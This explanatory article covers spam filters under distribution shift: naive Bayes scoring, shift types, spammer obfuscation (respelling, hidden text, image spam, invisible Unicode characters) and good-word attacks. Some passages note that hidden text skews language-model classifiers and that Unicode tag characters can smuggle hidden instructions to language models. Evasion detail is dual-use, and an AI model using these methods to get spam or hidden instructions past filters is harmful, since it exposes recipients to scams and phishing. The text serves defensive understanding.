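# Spam filtering under distribution shift: how filters fail when spam changes its form

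## What a spam filter learns and what it assumes

A spam filter separates spam (unsolicited bulk email) from legitimate mail. Most filters now contain a statistical classifier, which counts the features that appear in each class of messages people have already labelled and uses those counts to score new messages. This works as long as new mail resembles the labelled mail. When it doesn't, the filter faces *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Most machine learning systems encounter some distribution shift, but in email part of it is deliberate, because spammers earn money when a filter fails and so have a reason to rewrite their messages until it does.

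The handbook of TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI, covers this problem in its entry *Distributional shift*. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues write there that a filter may miss new spam whose form is unlike that of "the spam the automatic filter has been built on", and that the model is often "highly confident in its erroneous classifications".

That sentence combines wording from two sources. Its words about changed spam come almost verbatim from the publisher's cover text for *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. For the spam example, the TAILOR entry instead cites *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, but that paper covers a different problem, in which a filter trained on one group of users must serve a new user whose mail is different.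 The words about confidence match a remark about speech recognition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Speech systems trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones and often stay highly confident, and some of the paper's authors had seen this themselves. Neither passage reports a measurement on a spam filter, so both claims, though plausible, need evidence from spam.

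### From message to score

The programmer Paul Graham, in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), traced Bayesian spam filtering back to two papers at one conference in 1998, including *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues. Many email products of the time let users write their own filtering rules. Sahami and colleagues objected that users would have to keep retuning those rules as junk mail changed, and partly for that reason they wanted a filter that adapts by learning from the user's own mail.

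The approach became popular after Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), and Mozilla built it into its mail program. Graham told Haskins in an interview that he had only found a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.

Graham's variant is simple enough to run by hand. His program splits the whole message, including headers and HTML, into *tokens*, the units the filter counts. Letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs belong to a token, and any other character ends one. The program ignores case and discards tokens made only of digits. For each remaining token, it looks up roughly the probability that a message containing that token is spam, which it has computed beforehand from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. It then combines the fifteen probabilities furthest from 0.5.

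Suppose a message's full text is "Sorry, madam: very valuable promotion". Graham published the probabilities he calculated from his own mail for all five words. The last column converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because log-odds add up under Graham's formula.

| Token | Probability of spam (Graham) | Weight in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.99 | +4.595 |
| promotion | 0.99 | +4.595 |
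| valuable | 0.823 | +1.540 |
| very | 0.148 | −1.754 |
| sorry | 0.082 | −2.413 |

The sum is about 6.56, which converts back to a probability of 0.9986. Graham's threshold was 0.9, so the message goes to the spam folder. (A real message would also have headers, and their tokens would count too.)

The filter adds evidence for and against spam in the same sum, and the result can be close. The five words come from a real spam message that Graham analysed. The fifteen tokens chosen from that message contribute +21.5 for spam and −19.3 against, and Graham's final figure was 0.9027, just over the threshold.

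### Where the weights come from

The addition follows from Bayes' theorem plus one strong assumption. Let xᵢ be 1 if token i occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and let x stand for the whole list. Bayes' theorem gives

P(spam | x) = P(x | spam) × P(spam) / P(x)

and the same expression holds for legitimate mail. Dividing one by the other removes P(x):

P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) = P(spam) / P(legit) × P(x | spam) / P(x | legit)

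Nobody can estimate P(x | spam) directly, since almost every message is a combination of words that has never occurred before. *Naive Bayes* gets round this by treating tokens as independent of each other within each class. The probability of the whole list is then a product of one probability per token, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of spam = log(P(spam) / P(legit)) + Σᵢ log(P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit))

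Write aᵢ for the share of spam that contains token i and bᵢ for the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Absent tokens contribute terms too, and collecting those into a constant w₀ leaves a weighted sum over the tokens that are present:

score = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = log(aᵢ(1 − bᵢ) / (bᵢ(1 − aᵢ)))

A token found in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets a weight of about 3.2, while one equally common in both gets zero.

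Graham's method is a rougher version of this formula that ignores absent tokens and starts by assuming that spam and legitimate mail are equally likely. To reduce the risk of blocking legitimate mail, it doubles every count from that mail, which lowers most weights by log 2, or about 0.69. It also keeps each token's probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so no single token can move the score by more than 4.6.

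Sahami and colleagues stayed closer to the textbook version and focused on the choice of features. They kept the 500 most informative features from a pool of words, about 35 hand-picked phrases such as "only $", and about 20 other properties, such as the type of the sender's domain. On messages that arrived after the training mail, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk using words alone. With the phrases and other properties added, it caught 98.3% and misfiled no legitimate mail, though the test set had only 251 messages.

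*Logistic regression* compares the same kind of score, λ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ, with a threshold, but it learns the weights differently. Naive Bayes computes each weight separately, from how often a token occurs in each class. Logistic regression searches for the whole set of weights that makes the known labels most probable given the messages, without modeling how the messages were generated. If "click" and "unsubscribe" always appeared together, naive Bayes would count them as two independent pieces of evidence, while logistic regression could split the weight of a single piece of evidence between them.

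Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on the same mail, roughly half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled, with just under 290,000 features. When both filters were set to block the same share of legitimate mail, logistic regression let through 31% less spam. Although the two filters use the same form of score, the most extreme weights in logistic regression were four to five times as large as those in naive Bayes when put on a common scale.

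In both cases, though, training produces just a list of numbers. The sum reflects what a message offers or asks for only through the tokens that happened to accompany such offers or requests in the past.

### Two kinds of error

A *false positive* is legitimate mail that the filter treats as spam, and a *false negative* is spam that it treats as legitimate. Lowd and Meek express the false positive rate as a share of all legitimate mail and the false negative rate as a share of all spam. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

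For most people, losing a message from an employer is worse than having to delete an advertisement. Graham considered it an order of magnitude worse. He also pointed out that as a filter improves, people check the spam folder less often, so they are less likely to find a legitimate message put there by mistake.

The threshold depends on how much worse a false positive is than a false negative. Suppose it is k times as bad, and the filter gives a message probability p of being spam. Blocking the message has an expected loss of k(1 − p), and delivering it has an expected loss of p, so blocking is better when p is greater than k / (k + 1). Graham's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to k = 9. Sahami and colleagues required 99.9%, which corresponds to k = 999 and would let the "valuable promotion" message, at 0.9986, reach the inbox. The calculation is valid only if p is a reliable probability. Sahami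 and colleagues doubted that naive Bayes produces one, given its independence assumption, but they judged the 99.9% threshold reasonable after inspecting the values.

Sahami and colleagues also tested the filter on the 222 messages one user received in a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages (a false negative rate of 20%) and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones (a false positive rate of 1.7%). One of the three was spam that someone had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news stories the user did not much care about. On that basis, Sahami and colleagues thought the filter was good enough for commercial use. The sample is small, but it shows that an error rate does not measure how much harm the errors do.

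Delivering spam can also do more harm than blocking legitimate mail, though the reverse is usually true. Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *A review of spam email detection*, note that spam increasingly includes scams, malware and *phishing*, email that impersonates a trusted party to obtain money, passwords or access. One delivered phishing message can do more damage than many newsletters wrongly sent to the spam folder.

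### The assumption that mail stays the same

Every weight in a naive Bayes filter is a ratio of frequencies in old mail. When we use the filter on new mail, we assume that old and new mail come from the same joint distribution P(x, y), where x is the message as the filter represents it and y is its class. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe this as the standard assumption of textbook machine learning. If the assumption holds, the filter's error rate on a held-out sample of old mail is a fair estimate of its error rate next year.

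The assumption that new mail will resemble the training mail can fail even when spammers change nothing. Sahami and colleagues first tested their filter on messages from people's saved folders, after those people had already deleted much of their legitimate mail. A working filter also has to handle mail that people read once and throw away, so the week-long trial included all the mail the user received.

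*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) clarified confused terminology by classifying shifts according to which part of the joint distribution changes.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a filter whose new users receive much longer messages from senders in another time zone, while the relation between those features and spam is unchanged. The mix of mail is unfamiliar to the filter, but the old rule is still right.

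In *prior shift*, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not, so the share of spam rises or falls while spam and legitimate mail each look as they did before. In the data of Sahami and colleagues, junk made up 88% of the first collection but 20% of the mail in the one-week trial. A naive Bayes filter that used the first figure for the second mailbox would overstate the odds of spam about 29-fold for every message. This is easy to correct, because only the term log(P(spam) / P(legit)) has to change. Storkey, in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, adds that unlabelled mail can help to estimate the new share. For example, if most messages in a mailbox contain typical spam words, the spam share is very unlikely to be zero.

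In *concept shift*, the relation between x and y changes. For example, a customer might sign up for a shop's newsletter, lose interest after a year, and start to report it as spam. The right label for the same messages is now different.

### Why rewritten spam fits none of these neatly

Suppose a spammer rewrites a message so that people still understand it and still regard it as spam. For a person reading whole messages, this is plain covariate shift, because the input is new but people still use the same rule to decide what is spam.

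The filter works on tokens, however, and there the rule may well have changed. Ben-David and colleagues make the reason exact. Let f(x) be the probability that message x is spam, and let R(x) be the features that represent it. The correct label for a set of features z is then an average over all the messages that share those features:

f̃(z) = E(f(x) | R(x) = z)

The proportion of messages with a given feature that are spam depends on which messages are in circulation. Suppose a crude filter checks only for the word "invoice", and 10 of the 1,000 old messages containing it were spam. The right estimate for the word is 1%. If spammers then send 980 more messages containing "invoice", the right estimate rises to 50%, even though every reader would still label each message the same way.

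The other possibility is that the tokens are new. Suppose a spammer changes one letter in each of the two words that most strongly indicate spam in the example, giving "m4dam" and "pr0motion". People can still read them easily, but Graham's table has no entry for either string. Both therefore get his default spam probability for unseen words, 0.4, which is a weight of −0.41. The score drops from 6.56 to −3.44, and the probability of spam from 99.9% to 3%. The example is extreme because it has only five words and no headers, but the mechanism is general. Graham picked 0.4 by trial and error and explained that "spam words tend to be all too familiar". The default assumes that unseen words in future mail are more likely to be innocent than spam, which helps spammers who invent spellings.

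The formal categories also depend on the direction of causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the features determine the class, and prior shift for problems in which the class determines the features. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, also links covariate shift to features that cause the label. Spam fits either direction, because a sender decides to send spam and then chooses the words, while a recipient reads the words and then decides that the message is spam. From the sender's side, rewriting the message changes P(x | spam). Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call this concept shift, even though what counts as spam has not changed. If the spammer also sends more mail, P(y) changes too. They set such combined shifts aside as rarer than the others and, at the time of writing, impossible to solve.

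Storkey describes a better fit, which he calls *domain shift*. Some underlying quantity x₀ determines the class, but the observer sees only a transformed version F(x₀), and the transformation F changes between training and use. His examples include prices under inflation and photographs from cameras with different brightness settings. For spam, x₀ would be the offer that the reader understands, and F the way the sender spells and encodes it. The analogy is imperfect because a camera's brightness correction has a known mathematical form, which an engineer can estimate and undo, while a spammer can choose a new F for every campaign and will prefer one that is hard to undo. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues use the term *adversarial drift* for change that spammers design to defeat current filters, as distinct from ordinary change in topics and language. The term identifies the cause of a change but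 not which part of P(x, y) has changed.

Ben-David and colleagues also proved an upper bound on a classifier's error on new data. Leaving aside terms that shrink as the training sample grows, the error is at most the sum of the classifier's error on the training data, a measure of distance between the old and new feature distributions, and a quantity λ, which is the lowest combined error that any single available classifier achieves on both sets. The bound is useful when λ is small. They concede that one can construct cases where a rule fits the old data and is far off on the new, but they believe such cases do not occur in realistic problems. That seems reasonable for their experiments, which moved a grammar tagger from financial news to medical abstracts. It is a much less safe assumption for spam, because spammers are paid to construct such cases.

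If P(y | x) is unchanged, a standard remedy for covariate shift is to retrain on the old messages, weighting each one by p₁(x) / p₀(x), where p₀(x) is the old distribution of messages and p₁(x) is the new one. Kinds of mail that have become common then count for more. Storkey doubts that this is needed even for true covariate shift, since a model that has P(y | x) right gives correct answers whatever the mix of inputs. He argues that reweighting mostly helps models too simple to fit all the data at once. Reweighting can't correct for rewritten spam if the old mail contains no example of the new form, because p₀(x) is then zero, the ratio is undefined, and there is no message to weight.

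A few old examples of the new form barely help. Suppose one old message in 10,000 used the new form and one in five does now. That single old message gets a weight of 2,000. By a common rule of thumb, which divides the number of examples by their average squared weight, the 10,000 labelled messages are then only as informative as about 25 equally weighted ones. Amodei and colleagues note that the variance of such estimates is very large, or even infinite, unless the old and new distributions are close. They add that the underlying assumption that P(y | x) is unchanged is untestable, so a system relying on it can fail silently. Testing it for a spam filter would require fresh messages in the new form and someone to label them.

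## How spam changes its form while keeping its message

Before a filter can score a message, software has to decode the raw data into characters, separate the text from the HTML (the markup that controls page layout), and split the text into tokens, which are words or similar units. The recipient's mail program displays the same data on a screen. In *obfuscation*, a spammer exploits the differences between these two processes by writing or encoding a message so that people can still read it but the filter can't match it to what it has learned. For example, writing "m4dam" for "madam" changes the tokens. Other disguises take effect earlier, when the software decodes the characters or separates the text from the HTML.

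Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, traced nearly every recent attack to a weakness in the parser, the component that turns a message into tokens. A statistical filter learns its weights from mail, but a programmer writes the parser's rules in advance. Every copy of the program splits mail the same way, so a spammer who finds a gap by trial and error can use it against all of them. Zdziarski was writing from experience and gave no count of attacks, but most of the disguises researchers have described since fit his explanation.

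### Respelled words

Jáñez-Martino and colleagues show the common disguises by applying each to the harmless phrase "free spam message". One version is "F-r-e-e s p a m m1e1s1s1a1g1e". Under Graham's rules, the first and last words become long, unfamiliar tokens and "spam" splits into four single letters, so none of the three original tokens remains. Another version, "Fr33 späm mesasge", replaces letters with digits, adds an accent and swaps two letters in the middle of a word.

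Listing all the variants is impractical. If each of the nine letters in "promotion" has three readable forms, the word has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible spellings, and most will never have appeared in the training mail. Simply putting spaces inside spam words was enough to get past a Bayesian filter in a 2020 experiment by Kuchipudi and colleagues, cited by Jáñez-Martino and colleagues.

### Comments and hidden text

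With HTML, a spammer can keep words correctly spelled on screen while changing the order of their letters in the source. In another of the review's examples, a table sets the three words side by side, each running down its own column. A person reads down the columns, but a filter that removes the markup and reads the text row by row gets the first letter of each word, then the second letter of each, and so on.

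| Version | What the reader sees | Text the filter receives | Tokens under Graham's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | free spam message | free spam message | free, spam, message |
| Respelled | The three words, oddly spelled | F-r-e-e s p a m m1e1s1s1a1g1e | f-r-e-e, s, p, a, m, m1e1s1s1a1g1e |
| Set in columns | The three words, written downwards | fsm rpe eas ems a g e | fsm, rpe, eas, ems, a, g, e |

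Spammers have also split words with HTML comments, which are notes in the source that mail programs don't display. Graham's original program ignored comments when it split the text, so this did not affect it. Ordinary text made invisible is harder to deal with, because a filter has to work out what the recipient's screen will show. The sender might set the font size to zero, match the text colour to the background or place the text far outside the window. Researchers call hiding text this way *hidden text salting*. According to Jáñez-Martino and colleagues, spammers began using it around the mid-2000s, and it still appeared in spam from 2020.

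Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* describes the cases that Cisco's security researchers collected between March 2024 and July 2025. One English phishing email, which impersonated the retailer Harbor Freight, contained hidden French words that confused Microsoft's language detection. This matters if a filter chooses its rules by language. Talos also gave the full source of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, and asked for the email's intent. The model's output was "neutral", and adding a little hidden text changed it to "positive". In a similar test, hidden text changed the output from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". These two hand-made examples show that the effect is possible, but not how common it is.

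Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes a larger case. The email security company reported in July 2026 that it had detected more than a million such attacks since April. The recipient saw an urgent offer of expiring rewards, points or gift cards, while the filter also received invisible stories, small talk and project notes, full of words such as "puppy", "training" and "book". The senders used several hiding methods at once, so that if a security tool undid one, the others would still hide the text from the recipient.

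In Barracuda's example, invisible text in the middle of "password" keeps a scanner from finding the phrase "Your password expired", although the recipient reads it normally. The hidden stories instead leave the suspicious words intact and are meant to outweigh them, a form of the good-word attack. Barracuda argues that language models are vulnerable to both techniques because they often process the raw source without distinguishing visible text from invisible text. It adds that generative AI lets senders produce different filler for every message at almost no cost.

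Barracuda's million counts the attacks it detected. It doesn't measure how many similar messages reached an inbox, or how many more of the detected ones would have failed without the hidden text. The company also sells protection against the technique. The report is good evidence that senders use hidden text on a large scale, but weak evidence of how well it works.

Spammers may add some padding only to exhaust the scanner. Kopriva (2026), in *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment*, examined an attachment of about 2.6 megabytes from a message that an email filter had caught. The working phishing page took up only 11 kilobytes once decoded, and nearly all the rest came from a single comment containing more than 430,000 copies of the letter X. Kopriva's preferred explanation is that the sender wanted an AI-based scanner to run out of time or reach its size limit, though he calls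 this informed speculation.

### Text inside images

In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their whole message into an attached image, which most mail programs displayed as soon as the recipient opened the email. The subject and body often contained only random words or unrelated sentences. Text filters could analyze only this filler, because the advertisement itself was stored as image data.

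Image spam spread quickly. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, found attached images in 4% of the roughly 21,000 spam messages they received between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25% of the spam they received between April and August 2006. In a public archive of spam donated by users, the share rose from 9% in 2005 to 17% in the first half of 2006.

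They used *optical character recognition* (OCR), software that converts pictures of text into characters. They regarded the text in the image and the text in the body as two ways of coding the same message, so they ran OCR on the images during tokenising and left the later steps unchanged. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which in this form also compares a weighted sum with a threshold. They trained it only on text from subjects and bodies, to keep OCR errors out of its vocabulary.

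They then tested it on three batches of later mail, which together contained 445 spam messages with images. With 20,000 features and a threshold chosen to keep false positives to at most 1%, the classifier missed 36.9% of the image spam when it used only the subject and body. Adding the OCR text reduced this to 25.3%, and using only the OCR text reduced it to 19.0%, presumably because that also removed the filler. The results hardly changed when the researchers transcribed the images by hand (24.6% and 19.2%), so OCR errors had little effect.

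The result has two weaknesses. All the legitimate mail in the test came from the email archive of the energy company Enron and had no images, so the experiment could not show whether OCR would make the filter block legitimate mail with images. The spam images were also easy to read. Fumera and colleagues noted that spammers were not yet distorting the text in them but predicted that they would, perhaps by borrowing from CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

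Spammers adapted to image filters almost at once. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, published by Wang, Josephson and colleagues in 2007, describes how they did it. Filters had begun to run OCR on images and to compare them with known spam images by *hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file changes. Spammers responded to OCR by making the text wavy, rotating it, animating it or using irregular lettering. To defeat the hashes, they altered each copy slightly, which gave it an unrelated hash while a person would still see the same advertisement. Wang and colleagues found 17 ways of doing this, including random dots, coloured bars, frames and small changes in size.

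*Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007) measured how much the distortion helped. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, adds up scores from many rules and treats a message as spam if the total passes 5. Its OCR plug-in added 3 points if it found a listed keyword in an image. The team replaced the images in 1,779 real spam emails with a test image full of such keywords, distorted in three ways and to ten different degrees.

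The plug-in recognised every undistorted image. At the strongest distortion, which the team judged people could still read, it recognised none of the images with randomly coloured text and background, and none with cuts through the letters. It still recognised about 66% of the images with uneven letters on a background of random shapes.

SpamAssassin as a whole did much better than its OCR plug-in. With its naive Bayes classifier and internet checks (such as lists of known spam senders) switched on, it still caught between 75% and 90% of the most distorted messages, depending on the type of distortion. Distorting the image defeated the plug-in but did not hide where the message had come from. On the team's real image spam, SpamAssassin caught 80.8% without OCR and 86.8% with it. The plug-in recognised only about a quarter of the real images, and other rules would have caught most of those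 messages anyway.

Wang and colleagues used another feature that spammers could not easily change: spam images are sent in large batches of copies that look alike even when their files differ. Once ordinary methods had caught one copy, the system looked for near-duplicates. It set the permitted difference for each known spam image by measuring how far that image was from the nearest of 100,000 legitimate ones. The researchers report a false positive rate below 0.001% on 10 million non-spam images. However, their legitimate reference images came from photo-sharing sites and a stock collection, and a shop's promotional banner probably looks more like spam than a holiday photograph.

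Image spam also declined quickly. Symantec (2007) estimated that it peaked at nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007 and fell to 37% in March, 27% in April and 14.5% in June. By July it was 8%, according to SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down*. Other companies, which saw different mail, put the peak at around 40%. Some spammers moved their pictures into PDF files. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* reports Symantec's estimate that PDF spam reached nearly 20% of all spam that summer, then dropped below 1% by the end of August.

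Nobody has established why image spam declined. A director at the security company Marshal, quoted in techpartner.news' *The end of image spam* (2007), suggested better filters as a possible reason. Message size may also have mattered. According to Symantec's figures in Help Net Security's *Spam statistics*, most image spam was 10 to 50 kilobytes a message, while most spam the following winter was between 2 and 5 kilobytes, so a spammer with limited bandwidth could send several ordinary messages in place of one picture. Image spam did return at times. IBM recorded brief rises to about 13% of spam in October 2008 and April 2009. In the archive that Jáñez-Martino and colleagues studied, attached images almost vanished in 2017 and then became more common again.

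### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that most programs don't display. It also includes letters from different alphabets that look the same, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Swapping one for the other leaves a word looking the same to a reader, but software that compares character numbers won't match it to the original. Spammers have used these substitutions for years, along with invisible characters such as the zero-width space. Cisco Talos found one phishing email in which invisible characters separated the letters of the brand name Norton LifeLock.

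In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that used a less familiar set, the Unicode tag characters. These are invisible copies of the ordinary keyboard characters, which Unicode's designers originally meant for labelling languages. They had become well known among AI security researchers, who showed that a web page or email could use them to carry instructions that a language model would process but a person would not see. Microsoft wrote a rule to find such instructions in email, but it found phishing that contained none. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", in messages offering business loans and credit.

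The recipient saw the word "funding", but an invisible character between "fun" and "ding" kept a program searching for that exact word from finding it. Graham's rules would produce two tokens, "fun" and "ding", neither of which has much to do with loans. Many modern classifiers split text into fragments of words instead, but Microsoft explains that the extra character can also cause them to replace a familiar fragment with several rare ones.

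The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February, and volumes stayed high until mid-May except on weekends, when it nearly stopped. About 96% of the matching messages came from senders with finance-themed domain names, which the spammers built from a small set of words and replaced often.

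Those are counts of messages containing the characters, not of messages that got through. Microsoft says that other layers of protection, which did not depend on catching the characters, flagged more than 99% of the messages. These included machine learning classifiers and checks on the sender, links and domain reputation. So the disguise seems to have helped the senders little against Microsoft's full system, much as distorted images helped little against the whole of SpamAssassin. Still, 1% of 1.3 million messages is 13,000 a day, and the campaign may have done better against systems with fewer layers. Microsoft did not publish how its text classifiers performed on their own, which we would need to know to judge the trick itself.

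### What the spammer has to keep

A spammer earns money only when recipients understand a message and act on it. If d is the share of messages that filters deliver and r is the share of delivered messages that get a response, income depends on d × r. Suppose a disguise raises d from 10% to 30%. If it also halves r, d × r still rises by half, so the disguise is worth using. If it cuts r to a quarter of its previous value, d × r falls by a quarter, and the spammer would earn more by sending the plain version.

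Visible disguises are most limited in phishing, because the message has to look genuine. A bank does not write "acc0unt" or send notices in wavy letters on a speckled background, so a message that does looks fake. For this reason, Fumera et al. and Biggio et al. both expected phishing images to stay relatively clean and thought OCR would remain useful against them. Wang et al. similarly observed that spammers varied each advertising image but avoided obscuring it too much.

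Invisible characters and hidden text largely avoid this limit because the recipient sees a normal message, so the response rate need not fall. That may help explain why both of the large campaigns in 2026 used invisible changes. However, these changes leave things in the message's source that people rarely type.

### Undoing the disguise, and using it as evidence

The obvious defence is to *normalise* the text, converting different forms of the same content into one standard form before the filter looks for tokens. Microsoft's advice is to "normalize before you match". If the software deletes the invisible character, "fun" and "ding" become "funding" again, and the filter can use everything it has learned about that word. Other rules can decode characters written as numeric codes, remove hidden text and replace look-alike letters. Microsoft's system can also take a picture of the whole message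 and run OCR on it. Researchers introduced OCR to filter spam that had no text to read, and it now also helps check text that may differ from what the recipient sees.

Normalising works best when there is only one sensible way to undo the change, but respelled words often have several. A "1" may stand for an "l" or an "i", or it may be filler, as in "m1e1s1s1a1g1e". A rule that deletes digits inside words would repair that example but damage product codes. Removing invisible characters can also damage legitimate text. Persian spelling, for example, needs the zero-width non-joiner, one of the characters that spammers put between the letters of "Norton LifeLock".

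Hidden text is a different problem, because software can't always tell what the recipient will see. Talos points out that legitimate emails often contain separate layouts for phones and computers, and that the mail program hides whichever it doesn't need. Taking a picture of the message and reading it with OCR avoids some of this guesswork, but it takes more computing, and OCR can still misread distorted text. The main limitation is that someone has to think of each rule in advance. A program that removes zero-width spaces may leave tag characters in place because its author had never seen them in spam. Normalising also doesn't help when a spammer or a language model rewords the message in ordinary language, because there is nothing to undo.

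Biggio and colleagues proposed that when someone deliberately obscures the text in an image so that OCR can't read it, a program can look for signs of the obscuring. Microsoft likewise recommends treating tag characters as a strong warning sign. Software that normalises text should record unusual characters before deleting them, so that this evidence isn't lost.

Zdziarski proposed a parser that learns from disguises. It records which characters tend to appear in informative tokens, meaning those with a spam probability close to 0 or 1, and splits messages at the characters that appear mostly in uninformative ones. One resulting token, "s0r+C|ubs", had occurred in 12 spam messages and no legitimate ones. Zdziarski gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether the method improves a filter overall. It also needs the same disguise to appear repeatedly, which a spammer can prevent by generating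 a new spelling for every message.

A disguise is good evidence of spam only as long as legitimate senders rarely use the same technique. Talos found hidden content much more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but marketing emails also hide tracking images. The first version of Microsoft's rule matched harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, because those emojis include Unicode tag characters. After Microsoft excluded these emojis, most of the remaining matches still came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers.

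On 9 February that changed within a day, and nearly all the matches were phishing. A filter trained on the earlier matches would have treated tag characters as a sign of harmless mail. As with the word "invoice", the right weight for the feature depended on who was using it at the time, and it could change back just as easily. The same senders had been active before they adopted the characters and continued after they dropped them, when a rule that looked only for tag characters would have missed their mail.

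## Adding legitimate-looking words

A spammer can also keep all the words that suggest spam and add legitimate-looking ones until the message's total score falls below the filter's threshold. This *good-word attack* works because a filter that sums evidence treats no single word as decisive, so enough legitimate-looking words can outweigh any sign of spam.

The earlier message "Sorry, madam: very valuable promotion" scored 6.56, above the 2.20 that corresponds to Graham's threshold of 0.9. Adding two more words with the same score as "sorry" (−2.41 each) lowers the total to 1.74, a spam probability of 85%. The message then reaches the inbox, even though "madam" and "promotion" still add 4.6 each.

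Adding legitimate-looking words is harder to do successfully against Graham's filter in longer messages, because the filter uses only the fifteen most extreme tokens. An added word counts only if it is more extreme than one of those fifteen, though it may then displace a token that indicates spam. Filters that count repetitions are easier to fool this way. SpamBayes and DSPAM, two other filters of the period, counted a word once per message however often it occurred, but POPFile counted every occurrence. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains how a spammer could exploit that. In its example, including "sorry" three times would be enough to get the message past a filter that counted repetitions.

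Adding words may do more damage than the disguises described earlier. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) summarises a comparison by Ozkan and colleagues of attacks on two kinds of conventional filter. Adding or substituting words cut accuracy severely, while splitting and disguising words had limited effect.

### Guessing which words are innocent

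The spammer has to find out which words the filter counts as innocent. Graham argued in *So Far, So Good* that adding random words is "mostly a wash", because they are about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail. He had argued in 2002 that the most innocent words are the names of a recipient's friends and the terms the recipient uses at work, which differ for each person and which spammers can't know.

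In January 2004 the mailing list Information Security News carried a report of spam with a hundred or so random words added to each message. People disagreed about whether this worked, and their answers tended to match their commercial interests. Graham-Cumming (2006) noted in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that two companies selling other kinds of filter said added words defeated Bayesian filters, while Paul Graham and a company with a Bayesian product said they didn't.

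Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile, had run his own experiments in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, his filter delivered only 0.04% of the copies. He then sent himself the same message 10,000 times with varying random words, and included a remote image that signaled when a copy got through. He used the successful copies to train a second filter, which the BBC called "evil" in an account quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). This gave him a small set of words that could get spam past his original filter. Blocking remote images would have stopped the attack by cutting off the feedback.

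Finding legitimate-looking words can take less work than sending ten thousand messages to one mailbox. In *spam classification breaker*, a post to a mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported looking at the uncommon words that appeared near his email address online. About 40% of them were "pure ham", meaning strongly legitimate. This method worked less well than the one with feedback, but it weakens Graham's claim that a spammer can't discover a stranger's innocent words, because a program that already collects addresses from web pages could also collect the words around them.

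Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, compared adding common English words to spam with adding random ones. They trained SpamBayes and another filter, CRM114, on mail drawn from 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. For each number of added words, they then made 1,000 variants of one very short spam message advertising a spyware remover.

CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes, which can also rate a message "unsure", did much worse. With 50 common words added, it rated 984 of the 1,000 variants unsure and none legitimate. With 100 it rated 943 legitimate, and with 200 it rated all of them legitimate. Random dictionary words also worked, but it took far more of them. SpamBayes rated 269 variants legitimate with 200 random words and 858 with 400. Graham-Cumming wrote in a later review that 50 common words are enough to get past SpamBayes, which is true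 only if "unsure" counts as getting past.

All the variants came from a single message with hardly any header information. Graham-Cumming reports that critics objected to this because most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. The headers of a real message would have given the filter more evidence of spam, which the added words would have had to outweigh.

### The Hotmail experiments

Lowd and Meek worked on a much larger scale. They trained two filters on half a million labelled Hotmail messages from before May 2004, then tested them on 10,000 messages sent to different users in the first week or so of that month. Each filter served every user, so a word scored as innocent counted as innocent in everyone's mail, which weakened Graham's point about personal vocabulary.

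Each filter's threshold was set to block 10% of legitimate mail, and the weights were then rescaled so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.01 therefore provides 1% of the reduction that message needs to get through. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. On average, 132 of them would push a message one unit further towards spam under naive Bayes, and 555 would do the same under logistic regression (which Lowd and Meek call maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek, crediting Graham-Cumming, explain that most email had become spam and much of that spam was already padded with random words, so a randomly chosen word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail. Random words did help spam evade SpamBayes, and Wittel and Wu suggested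 that differences in training mail might explain why their result contradicted Graham-Cumming's.

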